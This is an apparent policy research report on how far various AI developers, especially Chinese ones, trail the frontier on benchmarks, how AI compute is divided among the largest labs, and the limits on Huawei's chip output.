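The private figure may be somewhat too high. Some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have helped closed models cross thresholds sooner. Several of the private tests are also only partly private. Choosing the comparisons required judging whether some untested model would have crossed a threshold first, and an AI model made most of those judgements.

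If the ECI understates lags as much as the public tests do, we should add the four-month difference between the two results. That would raise GLM-5.2's lag from 6.9 months to about 11 and MiniMax-M3's from 9.8 months to about 14, so MiniMax would no longer count as within twelve months of the most capable model. The right correction is probably smaller because the ECI already includes private tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

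### What public rankings miss

Independent testers cannot rank a model that its developer keeps in-house. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index by four points but was unavailable to the public, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had never released another model, Claude Mythos 5, to the public, so testers could not score it. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google system, AI Co-Mathematician, with no ECI score.

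Unreleased models can make the true gap larger or smaller than the measured one. If the leaders hold back their best models, followers are further behind than they appear. Google's August entry, which puts it 5.3 months behind, probably overstates the true gap. The entry is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, part of a line of fast, cheap models. Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was promised for June but still unreleased in September, according to Fortune.

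Restrictions on released models also complicate scoring. When Fable 5 refused a flagged question, Artificial Analysis passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8% of the index's tasks, so Fable 5's score of 60 partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

General rankings also miss specialists. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. ByteDance has no model in Epoch AI's August data, though Gul considers its Seedance video generator one of the most capable of its kind. Xiaomi is also missing, although its MiMo model was just behind Moonshot's best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index in June. So eleven developers within a year is probably an undercount.

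Developers can rank differently on a single kind of work than on a general index. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI agents that prepare taxes, three Anthropic models come first, followed by models from Meta and xAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is sixth, passing 4.8% of attempts, and the best Google model listed passes 3.2%. The margins are small, but Meta and xAI were both behind OpenAI on the general index in September. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ECI score with scores for four skills because one number cannot describe such differences. For instance, most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

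Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. But a high score on such tests does not guarantee good work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

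## What share of AI compute do the largest developers control?

At the end of 2025, five American developers were using computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, probably between a third and a half of the AI compute operating worldwide. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on guesswork, because neither parent company discloses how much of its hardware goes to its AI lab.

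### Compute used and compute owned

The compute a developer uses is a better measure of what it can build than the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but Google DeepMind has to share those chips with Google's other products and with cloud customers, including Anthropic.

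Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer has it available, even if it sometimes sits idle. Compute is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI leaves the compute Microsoft uses for this out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it and probably could not switch it to research. Epoch AI includes the compute behind similar Anthropic products because Anthropic pays for it. Adding the Microsoft compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, whereas such products account for roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

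### How Epoch AI estimated each developer's compute

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's figures for its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip fleet and a rough estimate of DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | an OpenAI memo on Anthropic's electrical power |
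| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip fleet and a rough estimate of the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | company statements and satellite images of two sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this power into H100e, Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time. It then divided the power by what each kind of chip draws when installed in a server, which gave about 890 H100e per megawatt. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely, or the whole site, including cooling. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending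 in 2025 and rental prices at the time, which gave a median of 1.64 million H100e.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because a rival may have reasons to get that number wrong, Epoch AI used a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Roughly half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt than the newest Nvidia chips. With an average of 865 H100e per megawatt, the estimate is 1.19 million H100e. Satellite and company data on Amazon's data centers support a figure of this size. Two campuses built wholly or mainly for Anthropic held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many other chips.

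Anthropic's spending matches the memo's figures less closely. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips that Amazon and Google design. Even so, Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

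SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval. Nearly all the company's compute was in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two sites near Memphis that held about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI added about 61,000 for rented and smaller sites, for a median of 615,000. Epoch AI's more detailed documentation gives a median of 635,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of an extension to Colossus 2 was already running. The difference hardly affects the five developers' total.

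The estimate for Google DeepMind multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The third number is the weakest. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half, which gives 46% overall. Some financial evidence supports a large share for DeepMind. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent almost $17 billion on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research, which is about 90% of the amount OpenAI spent on research and development. But the research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research alone at 40% of Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement once DeepMind's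 consumer products are added.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%. At the low end, DeepMind would have had about 1.1 million H100e, less than the median estimate for Anthropic. At the high end, it would have had 2.3 million, well ahead of OpenAI. Nobody outside Google can therefore say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

Meta's figure has the same weakness. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, with roughly three-quarters in operation, and it uses many of them to choose the posts and ads people see on its social networks. These recommender systems support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year, so they can justify a lot of hardware. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 thought these systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. Later that year Meta hired heavily for its new lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI put the lab's share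 at about half, with a range from 33% to 80%, and calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy". Epoch also added about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting.

### The share of the world total

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. Converting this to a share requires a world total, and chip sales are easier to count than chips in operation. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in storage, in transit or awaiting installation.

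| Assumption about chips | World total (million H100e) | Share of the five developers |
|---|---|---|
| all chips sold | 20 | 31% |
| in operation one quarter after sale | 16 | 38% |
| in operation two quarters after sale | 12 | 51% |

The 31% figure is too low because it divides the chips the five developers were running by all chips, including those not yet installed. The 51% figure is probably too high because, if installation takes two quarters, fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running too. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of both fleets in operation cuts the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the shorter delay. The best single estimate is therefore 38%.

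Errors in the five estimates widen the range. If the errors are independent, the total is likely between about 5.1 and 7.4 million H100e, or 32% to 46% of 16 million. Epoch AI published its own version of this calculation in May 2026 and concluded that the five probably had less than half. It warned that the numbers were more tentative than its usual data.

More than half of the world's AI compute was thus probably owned by others or used for other work. Epoch AI's list of likely uses includes recommender systems, smaller language-model developers, services that run open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics. Little of this compute was used to train frontier models, but its owners could use some of it for that. At the H100's peak speed for 8-bit operations, 100,000 H100e could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest publicly known training run, in 29 days, or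 in about four months at a quarter of that speed. Those 100,000 H100e are only 1% of the compute outside the five developers. A global chip shortage therefore does not explain why so few organizations do training runs of that size, although one organization may still find it very hard to assemble that many chips in one place.

### Concentration by compute, usage and releases

Among the five developers alone, the shares of compute are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. The concentration index is about 2,220. The effective number of developers is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5, because the shares are fairly equal.

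That index covers only the five developers, so it would be the same whether they used all the world's compute or a hundredth of it. An index for the whole world would also depend on how the other 62% was divided. If a great many small users shared it, the index would be about 325, an effective number of 31. If some users outside the five were as large as OpenAI, but none larger, the effective number could be as low as 10. The data cannot narrow this range because they leave out Chinese developers and any frontier work inside Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI (2026) says it began with the largest American developers because it knows the American industry better, but it believes these five had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026.

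The two firm-level indexes from Akimitsu, about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter and about 490 for released models, are lower. A dozen suppliers share most of OpenRouter's traffic and the largest has 19%, but these figures cover only requests sent through the platform. They exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI serves around a billion people, mostly through its own products. OpenRouter customers can also switch suppliers easily, so cheap models are likely to do better there than elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, against 33% for American developers. This does not imply that Chinese developers had two-thirds of the world's frontier capacity.

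Release counts have a different problem. They give every model equal weight, whatever its size, so a developer that publishes six small variants gets six times the weight of one that publishes a single model trained with a hundred times the compute. Neither measure shows how many organizations could build the next leading model. Both are better evidence that customers have many suppliers to choose from, which matters for prices.

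By country, Akimitsu finds the opposite. The index rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to 5,539 in the partial data for 2026, mainly because developers in the United States and China released a growing share of the models. The figures for 2025, the last complete year, are more reliable and still show very high concentration. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040 to 4,150, depending on how the other 17 models were divided, and an effective number of about 2.5 countries.

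An index by country does not show which country leads. OpenRouter's shares of 66% and 33% produce an index of about 5,450 whichever country has the larger share. Compute data cannot yet show which country leads either, because all five developers that Epoch AI covers are American. An index by country would be 10,000 only because the data includes no other countries.

These results are compatible on the question of how many organizations a government would have to correct. Two governments have authority over most developers of recent models. About five developers in the United States have very large amounts of compute. Customers can choose among a dozen or more suppliers, some of which do not train models at the largest scale.

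### Research, final training runs and serving users

Developers use their compute mainly for three things: experiments to find better methods, final training runs that produce the models they release, and inference, which means running finished models for users. The training-compute figures that regulators use include only the final training run.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and R&D. It spent around $8 billion on R&D compute, which Epoch AI equates to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. The R&D share had been higher in 2024, when OpenAI had fewer users to serve. Most R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, a pattern Epoch AI also sees at other labs. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

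Less information is available on the other developers, though Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. If all five developers had divided their compute as OpenAI did, they would have used about 3 million H100e for research and training, or 19% of the 16 million in operation. That share is a better measure of the compute used to build new models than the 38%, which includes serving users.

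A developer that controls its chips can change this division by moving some from serving users to research, if it is willing to lose revenue. A rule that limited only the final training run would leave most of a developer's compute free for experiments and for running models. This is a serious gap if the danger comes from a model's use inside the company, for example to speed up AI research.

### Spending and rented capacity in 2026

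Both OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly increased their spending since these estimates. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a report on its stock market listing filing (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

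If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be about $28.7 billion. That would be 57% of OpenAI's planned spending, up from 42% in 2025. The figures in Anthropic's filing do not separate spending on research from spending on serving users, so they don't show how much of the increase went into building new models.

Spending has probably grown faster than computing capacity. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, which was half of its compute spending for the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company wrote in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Largely as a result, Anthropic went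 from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic gets some of its new capacity from a competitor, SpaceX. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites by mid-2026, with 1.1 million left for its own AI lab. SpaceX has since signed a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI and agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month.

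Epoch AI estimates that the 110,000 chips in the Google deal are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price $4.50 per H100e-hour. The going rate under multi-year contracts in August 2025 was between $1.30 and $1.60. A developer that pays three times the price gets a third of the compute for each dollar, so shares of spending in 2026 are a poor guide to shares of compute.

Such deals can change the concentration among the leaders without adding any chips. If Anthropic had been using Colossus 1 in December 2025 instead of SpaceXAI, the five developers' combined share of world compute would have been the same, but their effective number would have been 4.3 instead of 4.5. SpaceX would have owned the chips in either case. Because SpaceX is both Anthropic's rival and its supplier, it has some influence over how fast Anthropic can grow.

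Anthropic's future compute commitments are far larger than its current spending. Of the $900.9 billion total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 80% more than Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter, though the commitments also include some costs other than compute. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

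These totals do not represent compute that either company controls today. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. 吕 reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments came with conditions or a right to cancel before they took effect. Some depend on partners who still have to borrow to build the data centers, and Anthropic warned that this capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if lenders become more cautious.

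## How many Chinese developers are near the frontier, and how far behind are they?

Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, were within six months of the most capable model in August 2026, and at least five were within a year. On most broad tests, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The two countries looked almost level in user votes and some popular rankings over the summer, but the gap grew again in the autumn.

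### The main Chinese developers

Gul argues that "dozens of companies" in China produce competitive models, and names fifteen. The table shows the nine Chinese developers picked out from the Artificial Analysis ranking of December 8 in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the technology site 虎嗅网. The lags are those calculated earlier from Epoch AI's August scores, so they refer to older models.

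| Developer | Newest ranked model | Position, December 2026 | Lag, August 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M4 | 12th (47 points) | 9.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13th (47 points) | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | 15th | 4.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 16th (42 points) | 6.9 |
| StepFun | Step 5 | 17th | no score |
| Tencent | HY4 | below 20th | no score |
| Ant | Ling 3.2 Flash | below 20th | no score |
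| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | below 20th | 6.2 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | below 20th | no score |

虎嗅网's headline that every Chinese model has dropped out of the top ten makes the Chinese position sound worse than it is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fill all ten places with several models each, and Meta and SpaceXAI have no model there either. Only one model ranks between the top ten and MiniMax-M4, so MiniMax is at worst the fifth-ranked developer in the world.

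MiniMax was the weakest of the five Chinese developers with a measured lag in August. Its M4 model scored 47 on the current index, up from 19 for its predecessor, M3, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M4 also completed 56% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 2% for M3. The two models were released six months apart, so a developer's low position in one ranking is weak evidence of how its next model will perform.

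Several companies are easier to judge by use than by capability. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third and Tencent's Hy4 Preview was fourth. Gul reports that Xiaomi, better known for phones, reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within a year of starting its model series. These are mostly cheap models, and heavy use is weak evidence of how close they are to the frontier.

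ByteDance is missing from the table because it has no recent general model with a score in either dataset. Meituan, a food-delivery company, is missing too. It released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan also maintain their own models.

### How many are within six and twelve months?

On the August scores, two Chinese developers were within six months of the leader and five were within twelve. DeepSeek missed the six-month cutoff by about a week and Z.ai by less than a month, so it is also defensible to count four Chinese developers as near the frontier.

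The twelve-month count is probably too low, because Epoch AI had no 2026 scores for several companies. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in April, two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). StepFun was just behind Z.ai in December. Adding Xiaomi and StepFun brings the count to seven. Tencent, Ant and ByteDance could bring it to ten, but the evidence on them is limited.

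"Dozens" is therefore a reasonable count of Chinese companies that build their own models, but much too high for companies near the frontier. Gul's claim that the leading companies keep changing is better supported. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged a Moonshot model to be China's best in November 2025, and CAISI (2025) remarked that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. By April 2026, DeepSeek had the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested. In September, 范 (2026) reported in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* that Z.ai was the highest-ranked Chinese company on the Artificial Analysis index, in seventh place, with Moonshot ninth and Alibaba thirteenth. By December, MiniMax and Moonshot were tied.

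The leading Chinese developers are also close to one another. In August, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 2.1 ECI points of each other, less than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Stopping whichever of them was ahead would therefore have delayed the Chinese frontier very little.

### What have independent tests found?

Epoch AI, which has the longest-running measurement, finds that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that period was American.

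CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. It combined the results with the ECI formula, but left out the steepness term and applied the formula to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

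The gap varied widely between fields. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only part of the set.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, putting it six months behind. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached the same result with a separate set of 70 narrow cyber tests. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight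 models through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, using two kinds of task (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one, ExploitBench, the model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must build an attack from it. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

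The other task was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so even a complete attack shows only that a model can break into small, poorly protected systems. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models.

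Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited the paper's finding when it concluded, with the House committee on China, that the assumed six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

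That conclusion is too strong, because Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and compared the two models on only one kind of work. On a wider set of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. For many defenders, the free availability of such a model now matters more than exactly how far behind it is.

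### Why do some measures show near parity?

Kimi K3's release in July produced the strongest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

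Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures China's AI gap with the US as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that this figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March.

A gap of a few percent in score can correspond to a lag of many months. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored just over 3% less than Fable 5 but was more than four months behind. Percentage gaps are meaningless on that scale because Epoch AI could have chosen a different zero point. On ordinary tests, the percentage gap depends on how many of the tasks are easy. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, CAISI's results would give a gap of 2% in mathematics and 44% on PortBench.

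Measuring in months avoids this problem, but the choice of tests still makes a large difference:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI, overall | UK AISI, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | – | 8 | about 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 6.9 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4 | – | – |

The lags on the Artificial Analysis index for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are from yaroslavvb, and the one for Kimi K3 is from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. That index gives the shortest lag for each model. scaling01 attributes this to the index's method, which at the time gave more than half the weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems and ignored how difficult each test was. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability, which seems right.

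Developers' own results are even more favorable. DeepSeek's tests implied that V4 Pro was two months behind, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot left out, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

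Artificial Analysis has since changed its index in ways that make Chinese models look weaker. Version 5, introduced in late October, raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, according to 虎嗅网, and added longer tasks in software engineering and scientific research. On the new research test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that model ranked fourth on the older version in October, with 55 points. By December it had fallen to thirteenth, with 47, because of both the new tests and new American models.

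The best estimate for the summer of 2026 is therefore a gap of about four to seven months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. There was near parity in a few areas, such as web design, where customers notice it most.

### Can CAISI's results be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American companies being ahead. In a Hacker News discussion of the V4 Pro test, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter noted that two of the benchmarks with the largest gaps, PortBench and the hacking challenges, were CAISI's own. The commenter suggested that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests or, less charitably, that American models do best on tests only the US government can run.

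CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek scored poorly on them. It also ran the models with the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' own scores, which rules out the most obvious technical mistakes. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%. In its later report, CAISI describes the hacking benchmark as public, so others can check that result.

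PortBench is secret, and outsiders cannot check CAISI's results on it. But it is one of two software tests in a suite that weights five fields equally, so it makes up only about a tenth of the total and cannot explain most of the eight-month gap. The choice of fields matters more. V4 Pro did badly in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, which together make up two-fifths of the weight, and the gap would have been much smaller in a suite that mainly tested science and mathematics.

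The better reason to trust the overall picture is that others have found something similar. UK AISI's cyber results agree closely with CAISI's, though AISI is a close partner and hardly neutral. Epoch AI, a private nonprofit, estimates a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.2 than CAISI does. The analysis of public and private benchmarks described earlier put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests. American officials also do not all gain from a large gap, since the House committees used a small one to argue for action against Chinese models. Results from a Chinese institute's own tests would still be valuable, because they could reveal weaknesses in American models that American testers have not looked for.

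### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Five percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 1 million, less than Anthropic was using. Chinese developers also rent chips in data centers abroad, but a US rule has restricted this since November 2026.

The compute gap between individual American and Chinese companies is just as large. Huxiu (虎嗅网) cites a December report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, which projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, compared with about 360,000 for ByteDance's AI lab and at most 50,000 for DeepSeek. ByteDance has the most compute of any Chinese developer, but it is not among those with the best-ranked models.

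China's main domestic supplier, Huawei, cannot close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Accounting for both number and speed, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

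The tightest limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Export controls restrict Huawei's access to foreign supplies, and Chinese production is still small. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or got through smugglers, and half use slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

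More memory would help Huawei only up to a point. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's own usable supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's manufacturing partner can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer. Huawei's chips are likely to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

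Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger site. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of power used for computing, compared with the 890 assumed for OpenAI. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

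Even so, Horinger is big enough for a frontier-scale training run. It could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest publicly known run, in 36 days at its peak 8-bit speed, or in about five months at a quarter of that speed. Chinese developers have mostly trained their models with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only 2.4 ECI points lower, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Distillation from American models may account for part of this efficiency.

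The chip shortage probably hurts more in experiments, post-training and serving users. MiniMax says it ran into power limits on several kinds of chip while developing M4, and that high-bandwidth memory was one of its main constraints. It redesigned the model to keep most of its working memory on ordinary solid-state drives, and says M4 now runs well on Huawei's chips. Its reinforcement learning (training by reward) used 20% as much compute as pretraining. MiniMax plans to raise this to 50%, according to 有机大橘子 (2026) in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. That will be difficult without more chips.

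有机大橘子 nevertheless argues that compute is not an absolute barrier, citing a statement by Anthropic that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, a Chinese company could do the final training run for such a model, but it would still have fewer chips for the experiments used to decide what to train.

### Will the gap widen or narrow?

The gap on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index widened from 12 points in late October to 18 on December 8. The top score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose by one point to 47. 虎嗅网 also compares this with a four-point gap in January, but that figure comes from an older version of the index and is not comparable.

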